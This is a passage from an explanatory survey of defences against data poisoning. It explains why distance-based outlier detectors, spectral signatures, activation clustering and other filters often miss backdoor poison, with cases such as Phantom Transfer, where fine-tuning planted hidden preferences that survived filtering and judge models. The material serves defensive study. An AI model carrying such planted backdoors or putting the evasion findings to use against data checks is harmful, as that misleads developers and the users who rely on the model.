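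Guessing an arbitrary trigger is not feasible. Hu and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which allows about 3.5 quadrillion three-token strings. An ordinary trigger is easier to find by accident. After fine-tuning, their largest model issued the command at least once in 32 samples on 92.2% of prompts with file paths from the poison, and on 92.0% of prompts with new paths of the same kind. An auditor would therefore need only a realistic task that happened to include such a path.

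Some of the models with a rare-string trigger also issued the command without it, in up to 0.06% of samples. At that rate, an auditor who drew 5,000 samples would have a 95% chance of seeing the command. However, the auditor would have to recognise the command as malicious, and other poisoned models issued it less often or not at all without the trigger.

Developers can audit their own training more thoroughly because they can add harmless test material to the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise to some training images and recorded it. After training, the model's gradients on the original images were slightly correlated with that noise, which should no longer be true if unlearning succeeds. Most of the eight unlearning methods appeared to work on a standard test, which checks whether the model still has an unusually low loss on the removed examples. The noise test showed that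 none had fully removed the examples' influence.

Zhang and colleagues suggest doing something similar in pretraining. Developers would plant harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates and check which survived post-training. They could then use the same models to test methods for finding backdoors, since they would know the triggers.

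## Why is distance in a learned representation an unreliable sign of an outlier?

Perplexity filters and test prompts let a developer assess a document or a model from the model's output. A developer can also look at the activations inside the model. A trained network encodes each input as a vector of activations, called its representation. Inputs with similar content often have similar vectors, so a developer might look for outliers by flagging any document whose vector lies far from the others.

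Most of the evidence on using distance to find outliers comes from a related problem, out-of-distribution detection, which involves deciding whether a new input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers usually fit the detector to clean data and then test it on kinds of images the network never saw in training. Searching a contaminated corpus is harder because the bad data also help define what counts as normal.

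### Two ways to score an input

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector z lies from the mean μ of the reference data, counting each direction in units of the data's own spread. Its square is

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix. If lᵢ is the deviation of z along the i-th principal direction of the data, and λᵢ is the variance in that direction, the same quantity is

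D²(z) = Σᵢ lᵢ² / λᵢ.

For example, if the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a deviation of 10 adds 1 to the squared distance along the first direction and 100 along the second.

With labelled data, the usual detector computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all of them, then scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. Unlabelled text has no classes, but this may not matter much. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) used a network trained on CIFAR-10 to detect pictures of house numbers, and found that a single overall mean worked as well as ten class means.

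Nearest-neighbour detectors do not assume that the data have a particular shape. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) divides every vector by its length and scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest reference vector:

r_k(z) = ‖ z/‖z‖ − z₍ₖ₎ ‖.

Both kinds of detector flag an input if its score exceeds a threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of clean inputs pass.

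To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve). Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as a ranking probability. In terms of the distance score s, it is

AUC = P(s(outlier) > s(clean)) + ½ P(s(outlier) = s(clean)),

for one outlier and one clean input drawn at random. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

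A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a corpus contains a million clean documents and 100 outliers. A threshold that passes 95% of the clean documents flags the other 50,000. Even if the detector catches every outlier, about 499 of every 500 flagged documents are clean.

### Outliers that hide themselves

If the reference data contain outliers, these inflate the spread that a Mahalanobis detector uses to judge them. This is masking, the effect that protected the reading of 1,000 in the list of ten. Suppose one of n readings deviates from the mean by u. The other n−1 deviations must add up to −u, so their squares add up to at least u²/(n−1). The sample variance is therefore at least

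[u² + u²/(n−1)] / (n−1) = n u² / (n−1)²,

and u is at most (n−1)/√n sample standard deviations. For ten readings this gives 2.85, the limit that defeated the three-standard-deviation rule.

The Mahalanobis distance has the same limit in any number of dimensions. The average squared distance over the sample is also fixed, at d(n−1)/n for vectors of d numbers. If n is d+1, the smallest sample for which the distance can be computed, this average equals the squared limit, so every point must be at the same distance. A detector fitted to 4,097 documents, each represented by 4,096 numbers, would give all of them the same score.

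Collecting more data does not help if outliers remain a fixed share of it. When a fraction ε of the data lies far from the rest in one direction, those points create most of the variance in that direction, so they lie at most about √((1−ε)/ε) standard deviations from the mean, however far from the rest they are. The limit is 3 for ε = 10% and about 10 for ε = 1%.

A point ten standard deviations out in one direction would be conspicuous in one dimension but not in the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian discussed earlier, because it adds only 100 to a squared distance that has a standard deviation of about 141 among clean points. Suppose 1% of the points lie 100 units away in a single direction and look ordinary in all the others. Scaling distances by the clean points' spread adds 10,000 to the outliers' squared distance, and the AUC is 1. But the outliers inflate the spread of the full dataset in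 that direction, so scaling by that spread adds only 98, and the AUC is about 0.69. Moving the outliers a million times further away would barely change this, because the spread would grow with them.

The remedy is to estimate both the centre and the spread robustly. If two of the ten readings are 1,000, the median distance from the median is still 0.25, and the bad readings are almost 4,000 times that far from the median. Robust covariance estimates do the same for vectors, for example by looking for the half of the data with the most compact covariance matrix. But like the filter, they can need an enormous number of points and may reject a genuine minority.

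A nearest-neighbour detector can miss outliers that resemble one another. With k = 5, this can happen with as few as six nearly identical pages, because each has five close neighbours within the group. Setting k to 300 would expose isolated groups of up to 300 pages, but it would also flag genuine subjects with 300 pages or fewer.

### Information that the network discards

Even with clean reference data, a detector can use only the information the network has kept. A network learns the differences between inputs that help with its training task, and may give very different inputs almost the same representation. Researchers often call this feature collapse.

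Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as outliers. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. A feature such as fur is enough to tell cats from vehicles, so the training task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, and its vectors for the two animals overlapped. Where the vectors overlap, no other distance formula could separate the two animals.

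To estimate how much information larger networks lose, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each of four ImageNet networks to separate the network's representations of normal images from those of known outliers. Even with labelled examples of both, the classifier could not clearly separate the hardest outliers. The researchers treat the remaining errors as unavoidable for any method that uses these representations, though a nonlinear classifier might avoid some of them.

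Long training can compress a classifier's representations further. The vectors for each class move closer to their mean, and the class means move towards equal distances from one another, a pattern called neural collapse. If the vectors in each class collapsed completely to their mean, the vector for a training image would encode only its class.

It is unclear how much compact classes harm detection. When Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a training objective that pulls each class together, the average AUC fell only from 0.948 to 0.937. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the compactness to improve detection. In their data, a clean image usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an outlier's distances are more even. They add the variance of these distances to the score and report better detection on three benchmarks, but their method needs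 labelled classes.

A language model probably keeps more information than an image classifier, because many features of a text help to predict its next word. Small differences can still disappear when a developer summarises a document as one vector. If that vector is the average of 1,000 token vectors, changing one digit of a date directly alters only one of them. The document's position would hardly move, just as its perplexity hardly changes.

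### Differences that receive too little weight

Outliers may differ from clean data in a learned representation even when their distance doesn't show it. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including those in which outliers look ordinary. The table shows results for an outlier that deviates by 10 standard deviations in one direction and by normal amounts in the rest. The data are Gaussian, and the detector uses their true spread.

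| Dimensions | Clean squared distance (mean ± standard deviation) | Outlier's mean squared distance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 ± 14 | 200 | above 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 ± 45 | 1,100 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 ± 141 | 10,100 | 0.69 |

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) observed this in a real network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They used CIFAR-10 images as outliers. The outliers deviated clearly more than clean images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, but those directions contributed so much to the total distance that the AUC was only 0.75.

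Their solution is a relative distance, which subtracts the squared distance D₀² under a single Gaussian fitted to all the data:

relative score = min over classes k of [D_k²(z) − D₀²(z)].

Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute about equally to both terms of the relative score, so they cancel. Using this score raised the AUC to 0.81, and from 0.83 to 1 in a simulation where the outliers differed in only one direction. If an unlabelled corpus is treated as a single group, however, the two terms are identical and the score is always zero.

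Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the directions with the least variance were better for distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. The nine directions with the largest variance gave an AUC of 0.88, and the other 503 gave 0.94. Those 503 were almost useless for the network's own task, since a classifier that used only them was right 20.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for one that used the top nine.

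The two results differ because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain photographs of objects and animals, while house numbers look unlike either. Li and colleagues showed that no fixed choice of directions suits every case. Selecting the best directions for a known set of outliers improved the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the 32 directions that worked best for one set made the detector worse at finding two other sets. So someone who does not know what the outliers look like cannot tell which directions to keep.

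The length of a vector can also distort its score. If z is Gaussian with many dimensions, its length should vary little. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that length varied widely in several image networks, both within and between classes. Short vectors had small distances whether or not they were outliers. Plain black images often produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so the detector can classify them as normal.

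A network can classify well and still detect outliers poorly. One with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet missed 58.2% of outliers in a difficult test set, using a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images. Another, with 84.5% accuracy and more regular vector lengths, missed 31.3%. Müller and Hein divided every vector by its length before computing the mean and covariance, which consistently improved detection across 44 networks. The best of them missed 18.4% of outliers in the same test set.

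Nearest-neighbour distances also become less informative in high dimensions, where a point's closest and furthest neighbours can be almost equally distant. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) gives the example of 50,000 random points in a 2,048-dimensional cube. To hold ten of them on average, a smaller cube must have sides 99.6% as long as the original's.

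Real representations are less extreme, because they vary mostly in a few directions. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's network, nine of 512 directions accounted for about 70% of the variance. Irrelevant coordinates still make outliers somewhat harder to detect. When Ghosal and colleagues trained a network to classify each image from only the most relevant coordinates, the average AUC of nearest-neighbour detection on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.85 to 0.91.

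### Moving to a new setting

A detector that works on one dataset may fail on another. Rashidi (2026) tested this in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* using surveillance video, where the anomalies included bicycles on a pedestrian walkway and people running. Rashidi fitted detectors to the representations of normal frames from one dataset, then scored frames from the same dataset or a different one. The table gives the average AUC for four image networks and three datasets.

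| Detector | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.707 | 0.505 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.704 | 0.497 |

When tested on a different dataset, both detectors were no better than guessing on average, but individual results varied widely. In a larger nearest-neighbour test with four datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.340 to 0.714 when the dataset changed. An AUC below 0.5 means normal frames from the new scene tended to get higher anomaly scores than the anomalies did. A new camera changes the background of every frame, which can move the representation further than the appearance of a bicycle does. The large distances then correctly indicate a new scene but do not help find the bicycle.

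These detectors were weak even before the setting changed. On the dataset they were fitted to, a threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames typically produced about 26,400 false alarms per hour of video (36,000 frames). This may be partly because they scored each frame separately and so could not measure movement. Detectors designed for video might transfer better.

A web corpus contains many kinds of text. A detector fitted to encyclopedia articles could give a high outlier score to a sensible forum post just because it is informal, and a low score to an encyclopedia article that contains false claims.

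### The same data in different coordinates

A more accurate model of the clean data would not be enough to fix these failures. For a Gaussian, ranking points by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by probability density, and nearest-neighbour distances are small where the data are dense. Generative models can estimate the density of data with a more complicated shape, but those trained on CIFAR-10 failed to recognise house numbers as outliers. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even an exact density would not be enough to detect outliers reliably.

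Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates. If an invertible function f converts a value x into new coordinates, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

In many dimensions, f′(x) becomes the factor by which f stretches volume near x.

Suppose 99% of the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 1% lie evenly between 1 and 2. The densities are 0.99 and 0.01, so the second group looks like the outliers. If we stretch the first interval to a length of 990 and leave the second unchanged, the densities become 0.001 and 0.01, and the common values now look like the outliers. The stretching loses no information, since we can undo it exactly.

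Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a suitable invertible change gives every point a density equal to its score. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, an invertible change can swap the densities of a typical point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a network to produce Gaussian representations therefore does not ensure that the points far from the centre are outliers.

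The Mahalanobis distance stays the same if we rotate all the vectors or stretch them in some direction, because the covariance matrix changes to match. But nonlinear transformations alter it, and neural network layers transform their inputs nonlinearly, so a detector may rank the same documents differently at different layers.

The stretching argument applies directly to representations, because they are vectors of continuous numbers. It does not apply to the probability of a text, because text consists of separate tokens, but Le Lan and Dinh point out that choices such as how to divide text into tokens can have a similar effect.

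A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. The earlier formula for the share of bad data at a point x is such a case. With P and Q as densities, it becomes

r(x) = 1 / [1 + (1−ε)P(x) / (εQ(x))],

which depends on x only through the ratio P(x)/Q(x). A low P(x) does not make a point suspicious if Q(x) is lower still. The difficulty is that Q is the distribution of the bad data, so using the ratio requires a guess about what they look like. Ren and colleagues' relative distance is also a density ratio, with a Gaussian fitted to the whole training set in place of Q.

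### When distance works well

Distance-based detectors can be accurate when outliers differ from clean data in ways that the network's representation captures. Ghosal and colleagues compared detection methods on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour detection had an average AUC of 0.96 on outliers that looked very different from the training images and 0.88 on outliers that looked similar to them. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 and 0.79.

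Training the network on a closely related task can make distance a much better sign of an outlier. Ren and colleagues used the language model BERT to detect requests that fell outside a known set of categories. With the pretrained model, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.75 and the relative distance 0.92. After they fine-tuned BERT to classify the known requests, both reached 0.98. They suggest that fine-tuning removes directions that do not help distinguish outliers.

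But more training can make the plain Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting outliers. In a test on DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, the same group trained a network from scratch and found that the AUC of the plain distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53 as the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The AUC of the relative distance rose to 0.69 over the same period.

A detector can learn from known outliers which differences matter. Ray trained a small network to combine the Mahalanobis distance with two other scores, using 5,000 pictures of house numbers as examples of outliers. Its average AUC was 0.948, compared with 0.897 for nearest neighbours. But one of the three test sets consisted of other pictures from the same house-number collection, so the average partly measures how well the detector finds outliers like those it was trained on.

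### What a learner can guarantee from clean examples

All these results depend on the kind of outlier, and some assumption about outliers is unavoidable. Fang and colleagues study a learner that sees only clean examples and must then separate new clean inputs from outliers. They prove that no algorithm can do this as well as possible for every pair of clean and outlier distributions, and conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector. One obstacle is that the two distributions may overlap, but some of their impossibility results hold even without overlap.

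Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out which extra assumptions are enough. They distinguish learners that succeed after some unknown number of examples from learners for which we can state a sufficient number in advance. In the table, a distribution's region is the set of places where its data can occur.

| Assumption | Success after enough examples | Sufficient number known in advance |
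|---|---|---|
| Clean and outlier regions do not overlap | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| A gap wider than τ separates the regions | Yes | Yes, if the clean region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the clean or the outlier density varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the clean region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the clean region is convex (has no holes or dents) | Not guaranteed in two or more dimensions | Not guaranteed in two or more dimensions |
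| No overlap, and the clean region is convex and its distribution has a density | Yes | No |

Even if outliers never overlap with clean data, a learner may not be able to detect them. If 1,000 clean examples are scattered between 0 and 1, the clean region might be the whole interval, or it might have a tiny hole around 0.5 where outliers occur. However many examples the learner collects, there could be a hole too small for them to reveal.

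Suppose every outlier is more than some distance τ from the clean region. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 can then accept an input if it lies within τ of a clean example and reject it otherwise. This simple detector never accepts an outlier. At first it rejects many clean inputs, but it rejects fewer as the examples fill the clean region.

Filling the region can take an impossible amount of data. If the clean data are spread evenly over a cube with 20 dimensions and sides of 10τ, the detector needs more than 10²⁰ examples to accept even half of that data. Detectors can need far fewer examples when representations lie close to a few clusters or vary in only a few directions, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

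The guarantee also requires every reference example to be clean. If one bad page enters the reference data, the detector accepts everything within τ of it, including other bad pages like it.

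## Can filtering find poison that looks like ordinary data?

Natural outliers can differ from clean data in any direction, which is one reason distance from clean data is often a misleading sign of poisoning. Poisoned examples have something in common because together they have to teach the model the same behaviour. Most backdoor detectors therefore look for a group of similar examples rather than single points far from the rest.

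### How good would a filter have to be?

Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. In a corpus of 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 260,000 clean ones. About one flagged document in 1,050 would be poisoned. Checking every flagged document by hand, at one a minute, would take more than 4,300 hours.

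But a developer can delete everything the filter flags without checking it and lose only 0.1% of the clean corpus. Ordinary quality filters discard far more, and those in Graf and colleagues' test rejected about 94% of the pages that reached them. The loss would matter only if it fell mostly on one kind of text, since 260,000 documents could be most of a corpus's text in a small language.

A less accurate filter could still stop an attack. If it catches a fraction d of the poison, an attacker who wants N documents to survive has to plant N/(1−d). The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, so a filter that caught just over 60% of the 250 would probably have prevented it.

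| Share of poison caught | Survivors from 250 documents | Documents needed for 250 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 240 | 260 |
| 39% | about 153 | 410 |
| 60% | 100 | 625 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |

False alarms are therefore a minor problem at this scale. Catching enough of the poison is harder, especially when it is unlike any the developer has seen. Developers can measure a detection rate only on known attacks, and an attacker may plant a different kind of poison.

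### Looking for a group within a class

Tran and colleagues introduced a detector called spectral signatures in 2018. It applies the idea behind the high-dimensional filter to each class of a labelled dataset:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the examples with one label, record the network's activations for each, and subtract the mean.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most.
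4. Score each example by its squared deviation along that direction, and remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples that the developer wants to guard against.
5. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network on what remains.

Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same year, also trains a model on all the data and groups the activations by label. It compresses each label's activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means. In a clean class, the two clusters should be similar in size, so a much smaller cluster probably contains poison.

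Both methods can flag ordinary variation as poison. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images and 250 poisoned ones, and the poisoned ones lie 10 units away in a direction where the clean images have a variance of 1. The poison raises the variance in that direction to about 5.5. If the clean images also differ in brightness, with a variance of 25, spectral signatures will use the brightness direction and remove the brightest and darkest images. K-means will split the class into bright and dark images for the same reason.

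Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE in 2021 to deal with this. It robustly estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples in each class, then rescales the vectors so that clean data vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variance in brightness falls to about 1, and the direction of the poison now stands out with a variance of 5.5. SPECTRE then removes outliers with quantum entropy scoring, the method that found few outliers when Anderson and colleagues tried it on steering vectors.

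All three detectors assume that the poisoned examples are a minority of their class and that the network represents them differently from the rest. Labels help because most attackers give every poisoned example the same label, which concentrates the poison in one class. In the class above, the poison is 4.8% of the examples, so it doubles the variance in its direction if it lies 4.7 standard deviations from the clean images. Among 260 million unlabelled documents, 250 poisoned documents would have to lie about 1,020 standard deviations away to have the same effect.

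A developer could sort the documents into groups by subject, but at 5,000 documents per group there would be 52,000 groups. If the poison covers many subjects, most poisoned documents will be the only poisoned one in their group, and none of these detectors can find a cluster of one. If the sorting instead groups the poisoned documents by what they share, they may make up most of their group. A search for a small cluster could then fail, though a person who read the group might notice something odd.

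The second condition, that the network separates poison from clean data, can fail even when the data is labelled. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that detectors relying on this separation work against a broad range of attacks. But they cite a finding by Qi and colleagues that an attacker who expects such a defence can defeat it.

### A planted trigger or a natural feature?

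Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, no detection method can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature of the data.

Their main example uses ImageNet. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged, so they were all still correct. A classifier trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hat worked as a trigger even though a picture of a cat in a hat is plausible.

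A second example needs no change to the training data. Classifiers trained on standard ImageNet rely so heavily on tennis balls that adding a small one to another picture can change the predicted label to "tennis ball". Other researchers found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes a classifier more likely to label them "deer".

Two datasets can contain exactly the same pictures and labels even if photographers happened to meet many cats in hats for one, while an attacker added the hats in the other. A filter that uses only the data must treat both datasets the same way, so it either deletes good pictures from the first or keeps poisoned ones in the second. This is the same kind of argument as the one with two contaminated Gaussians that look identical. A developer can tell the two picture datasets apart only with outside information, such as where the pictures came from or how often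 cats wear hats.

Text has natural triggers too. If every page of some website opens with the same unusual phrase and continues in German, an ideal next-token learner will switch to German after that phrase. An attacker who wanted the language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues could have produced the same pages. The origin of the pages may not matter to a developer who cares only about the model's behaviour, since anyone who discovers the phrase can use it. But a filter that removed every such association would also remove much of what a model should learn.

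Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind existing defences. Some defences assume that poison forms a separate group in a network's representation. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which is not true of the hat. A third kind assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones, but it can if the poisoned examples have correct labels.

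### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they tie to the success of the attack itself. They define a feature as anything an input either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the average score that a network gives to the labels of examples with the feature, when its training data contain exactly k other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature at k is the improvement from one more example:

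s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k).

Suppose that p training examples contain the trigger, and that each network trains on a random fraction α of the data, so that it sees about αp of them. The assumption is that

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for some positive δ and every other feature that also appears in p training examples. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

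For an attack to succeed, g must rise from a low value without poison to a high value with all p poisoned examples, so the trigger must be strong somewhere in between, though not necessarily at αp. In one test with 5% poison, a random half of the training set already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made almost no difference. Ranking images by their contribution to the trigger's measured strength gave an AUC of only 0.61. Training on a random 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99. A developer who doesn't know how much poison there is can't be sure which fraction to use.

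The detector based on this assumption works as follows:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data.
2. Use the results to estimate, for every pair of training examples, how much including one raises the networks' score on the other.
3. Search for the set of examples that raise one another's scores the most.
4. Remove the examples that the search selects most often, and train a new network on the rest.

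The researchers prove that if the estimates in step 2 are accurate enough and δ is large enough, the best set in step 3 consists of exactly the poisoned examples. Finding that set is NP-hard in general, so in practice they use a shortcut that the proof does not cover. They start from a random set and swap examples for as long as this improves the result, repeating this 1,000 times for each of several possible set sizes.

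They tested the detector on eight attacks against CIFAR-10 classifiers and compared it with four other detectors. For four of the attacks, the table shows how often the retrained network correctly classified test images containing the trigger, as a percentage, so higher is better. On images without the trigger, the undefended networks were right about 87% of the time.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest-feature detector |
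|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison, first set-up | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 20.2 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison, second set-up | 49.6 | 48.9 | 78.2 | 45.3 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| Correct labels, 5% poison | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 51.2 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Correct labels, 10% poison, weaker attack | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Activation clustering did little against any of the eight attacks, and SPECTRE did little against the six for which it has results. Spectral signatures stopped some attacks almost completely and hardly affected others. The strongest-feature detector was the most consistent, ranging from 83.1% to 85.1% across all eight.

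Inverse self-paced learning, the best of the older methods in this comparison, assumes that poison doesn't help a network with clean examples. It beat the strongest-feature detector on six of the eight attacks and reduced accuracy on clean images less, but did much worse on the last attack in the table. The strongest-feature detector's new assumption therefore made it more reliable across attacks, but not the best defence against most of them.

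The strongest-feature detector also discarded 10% of the training set, or 20% in one test, to remove poison that made up between 1.5% and 10% of it. A larger obstacle to using it on web text is the computation needed to train so many models. For 260 million documents, the table of pairwise effects alone would have about 68 quadrillion entries. The strongest features in a text corpus may also be harmless repetition.

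### Text that reads normally

Filters that look for unusual text need less computation than methods that train a model on the corpus many times. Furukawa and Oprea tested several of these filters in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), using a dataset of 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make a fine-tuned model reveal questions that other people had contributed. They were fluent and on topic, with no harmful content.

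The researchers applied each of three anomalous-text detectors to the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together, and flagged the most unusual 2% each time. Five of the nine combinations found no poison. The best found 39% of the poisoned responses, and 37% of the responses it flagged were poisoned.

They also asked a language model to judge each example for relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities. It flagged about 4% of the poisoned examples. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with 1.9% of the whole dataset, so choosing examples at random would have worked about as well.

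These results cover one attack on one dataset, and a developer willing to discard more than 2% of the data would probably have caught more of the poison. But the tests were easier than searching a pretraining corpus in one respect, because the poison made up almost 2% of the data. The detectors failed because most of the poisoned examples were not unusual individually, and the attack worked through the association they taught together.

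### Comparing pictures with their captions

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had much more success by looking for such associations in datasets of pictures with text. The method encodes each picture and each text with pretrained networks and finds its ten nearest neighbours. If many different pictures share the same false caption, the pictures closest to one of them will mostly have other captions, and the captions closest to its caption will belong to unrelated pictures.

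TraceGuard measures this kind of mismatch in several ways. It also counts how often short phrases recur, and checks whether deleting a phrase from a caption would bring the caption closer to those of similar pictures. It uses these measurements to rank the examples in five ways, then looks for examples near the top of several rankings. The amount of data it removes depends on how sharply the suspicious group stands out, so a developer does not have to supply the contamination rate.

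Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. The best alternative filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean examples. After training on the filtered data, the attack's success rate was at most 1% in 13 cases.

Removing most of the poison did not always stop an attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate test of the same attack, removing every poisoned example cut the success rate to 1.6%, while removing only those TraceGuard found left it at 79%. As with the 250 documents, the number of poisoned examples left in the data matters more than the percentage caught.

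The method's performance also depends on the test conditions. In the main comparison, TraceGuard found all the poison from one attack, although it made up only about 0.3% of the data. When Li and colleagues drew new samples of clean and poisoned examples for the same attack, TraceGuard missed all the poison at each of the four contamination rates they tried below 5%. Replacing the pretrained networks with another pair reduced the share of this attack's poison that TraceGuard found from 100% to 1%.

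The researchers simulated attackers who knew how TraceGuard works. Some changes that hid the poison also ruined the attack. But in one case, the share of poison removed fell from 100% to 13%, and without a defence the changed attack was at least as effective as the original.

On datasets without poison, TraceGuard still removed 5–10% of the examples, and 20% when the data came from a mixture of sources. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. TraceGuard responds to unusual relationships between examples, which can occur without poison.

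At the average false-alarm rate, a filter like this would delete about 14 million of 260 million clean documents, which a developer might accept if the losses were evenly spread. But TraceGuard gets most of its information by comparing two descriptions of the same thing, a picture and its text, and an ordinary web page usually has only one.

### When all the data carry the poison

The detectors built for image classifiers did no better on a recent attack against language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on instructions with short, ordinary-looking answers that gave the models a hidden preference for one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They measured the effect by asking 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite president", apparently once each, and counting how often the answer named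 the target.

The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, one of which was only a control that removed a random 10% of the examples. Four of the others encoded each instruction and answer as a vector, then applied activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE or isolation forest, which flags points that random cuts easily separate from the rest. Another used a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, which a real defender would not have.

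The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini named the target, as a percentage of the answers, after training on the filtered data.

| Target | Random removal | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66 | 56 | 72 | 56 | 50 | 34 |
| Reagan | 78 | 64 | 78 | 82 | 68 | 56 |
| Stalin | 59 | 49 | 65 | 57 | 76 | 0 |
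| United Kingdom | 36 | 30 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 36 |

None of the four representation-space methods was clearly better than removing examples at random. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack but not the other three.

Those four methods each look for a minority of suspicious examples, but every example in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to differ from. Their failure therefore doesn't show that they would miss a small amount of the same poison in clean data.

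A small amount of poison might do little harm anyway. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poison rather than the number of poisoned examples. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, and r(x) probably explains the difference. Draganov's poison has no trigger and consists of answers to ordinary instructions, so clean answers to similar instructions compete with it. The attack is therefore more dangerous to someone who fine-tunes on a dataset from a single untrusted source than to someone who pretrains on the whole web.

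The researchers also made a version with a trigger, using a dataset that was half clean. This version survived the two strongest defences they tried on it. In one, they had another model rewrite every answer. In the other, they gave a language model a full description of the attack and asked it to remove suspicious examples.

Those two defences only partly weakened the original attack. Across four models and four targets, the models named the target in 56% of answers after random removal, 48% after filtering by the informed judge, and 36% after rewriting. Models trained on clean data named it in about 0.25% of answers.

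Direct questions to the finished models revealed more than the filters did. When a separate model judged the answers, it reported that something was wrong in every evaluation of the models with an ordinary hidden preference, compared with 30% for a clean model. This worked much less well on the models with a trigger. (Koh and colleagues had already shown that poison could beat filters on simple classification tasks, as Draganov and colleagues note.)

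The judge and a second filter, which looks for unusually frequent words, both removed every poisoned example from an older attack that planted a rare word as a trigger, even without a description of the attack. On the hidden preferences, the word filter caught between 4% and 5% of the poisoned examples. The judge caught about 1% or less, or at most 6% with a full description of the attack. A developer who tested both filters only on the rare-word attack would have missed this weakness.

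## What can be guaranteed without finding the poison?

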